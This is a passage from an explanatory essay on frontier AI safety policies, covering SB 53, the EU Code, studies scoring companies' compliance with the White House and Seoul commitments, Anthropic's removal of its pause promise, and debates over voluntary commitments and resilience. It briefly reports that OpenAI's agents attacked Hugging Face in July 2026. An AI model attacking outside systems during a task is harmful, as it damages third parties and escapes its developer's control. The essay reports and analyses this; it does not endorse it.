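Some of the companies' promises were then reflected in law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares passages from the company policies with the EU Code and California's SB 53. Nine of the 12 policies include thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the Code and the law both call for. The Code also says that the levels of risk must be measurable and that at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. California's legislators drew the connection to company policies themselves. They wrote in SB 53 that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was not good enough to protect the public. The finding is quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases.

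This is the strongest link, because the legislators modeled a law on company practice and justified it by that practice's shortcomings. For the EU Code, the evidence is mostly its structural similarity to company frameworks and the opinion of informed observers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

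The idea has also reached China, so far in voluntary form. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework in July 2025. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for more caution, and crossing a "red line" can halt a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory, and argue that the policies would fit easily into the prevention and monitoring stages of the country's existing emergency planning.

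The idea took two years to go from METR's post to Governor Newsom's signature, which is fast for legislation. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The White House obtained its first AI safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies made eight promises, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and sharing information about risks.

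In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

The most detailed study of the Seoul commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI compared each published framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

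| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies | 16 signatories | The 12 that published a framework |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | The text of each framework |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% |
| Typical score | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) |
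| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The two sets of scores are not comparable because Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly modest evidence that a company had done what it promised, while Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding standard that no AI company had yet met.

In the White House study, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17% according to the abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores for individual companies.) Some companies may have had good security without disclosing it, since they had not promised to publish the details. The high average for labelling AI-generated content, 92%, is also misleading, because the half of the companies that made no image or audio models automatically received full marks.

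Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or the companies that took safety most seriously may have been the ones that joined. Wang and colleagues could not tell what any company would have done without the commitments. They recommended that, six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they had done about it. These reports would take little effort and would make the next study much more informative.

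A simpler first test of the Seoul commitments was whether each company published a framework at all. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on people's devices. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test just after the February 2025 deadline and found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise.

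Among the companies that did publish, Stelling and colleagues found that all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but most companies could improve a great deal by adopting methods their competitors already use. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

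Neither study measured what companies do in private. A company's framework can also look better than its conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. An earlier draft of that framework had contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber abilities. The final version, published a month after the model, left those thresholds out. The SaferAI team also disclosed a conflict of interest, since it had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

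OpenAI came first in one study and a close second in the other, at 33%. Yet its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A high score is not evidence that a company has its models under control, though good documents may still reduce risk.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework scored highest, but in February 2026 the company removed its most demanding part. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation.

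Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often did not show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, as the company had expected them to. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could meet some of the higher security standards without government help. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

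The company has replaced its promise to pause with a published list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts review these reports only in limited circumstances. The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more positive. They preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would probably not keep. The promise had also never been absolute. An early version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and a later one let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

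METR had foreseen this problem in 2023. It suggested that a developer might continue development if competitors made a pause pointless, but only after pressing hard for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new risk reports could partly provide this disclosure if the company is willing to say in them that work on its own models is no longer safe.

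Anthropic did not strictly break the commitments it made in Seoul, because they allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why. This is a serious weakness, since a company can withdraw its promise to stop before it ever has to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the same structure, and the White House accord that Anthropic and its rivals signed in September includes no promise to pause.

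### Three readings of the record

Some people think the cooperation produced the knowledge needed for later rules. In 2023, METR hoped that voluntary policies would be a testbed and that the people who had run them would become valuable to regulators. Anthropic believes this has largely happened, as do Williams and Freund. Computer Weekly reported that Bengio, who wanted regulation to follow, called the Seoul commitments "an important step forward".

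The finding in SB 53 supports them. Better evidence would be a record of legislators changing a rule because a company had tried something that failed. The EU's AI Office can also test this view now that it receives companies' frameworks. If its staff can use them to spot a dangerous model or a broken promise, the years of voluntary practice were worthwhile. But if the documents are too vague to check, as the SaferAI scores suggest many were, those years will have given regulators a document format and little useful information.

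Critics think that voluntary promises let governments and companies delay binding rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the commitments are "self-referential", because companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Companies can also revise the commitments on their own, and competition gives them a reason to weaken their promises. The paper accepts that several companies have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. It argues that the promises are weak, but the claim that they delay binding rules also assumes that governments would otherwise have passed stronger laws.

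The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law. Readers of METR's post had worried from the start that company policies would take the place of regulation, and in October 2023 METR edited the post to say that it did not intend them as a substitute.

But the EU and California passed AI laws during these years, and the change of administration in Washington explains much of the federal delay. The critics would have a much stronger case if they had letters or notes in which lobbyists or officials cited the voluntary promises as a reason to drop a bill. The nearest example so far is Britain, where the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

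In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask instead what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. For instance, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials still take years, so someone has to find faster ways to test drugs. They want to reform institutions and make resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing AI risk. They call resilience "the most neglected component today".

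They disagree with AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making each model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. On this view, governments should spend less effort on forums about extreme risk and more on the hospitals, banks and regulators that will have to cope with AI.

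This dispute is more about priorities than about whether to cooperate, since all three contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Resilience also has a practical advantage, because a country can protect its own hospitals without American consent or early access to a model.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, which partly supports their view. More cases where the damage depended mainly on how well the target had prepared would strengthen it. An attack that defeated well-prepared defenders would count against it, and so would AI that improved itself faster than institutions could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for signs of such self-improvement by regularly testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents pass, there will be less time to build resilience and a stronger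 case for making developers prove that a model is safe before they train it.
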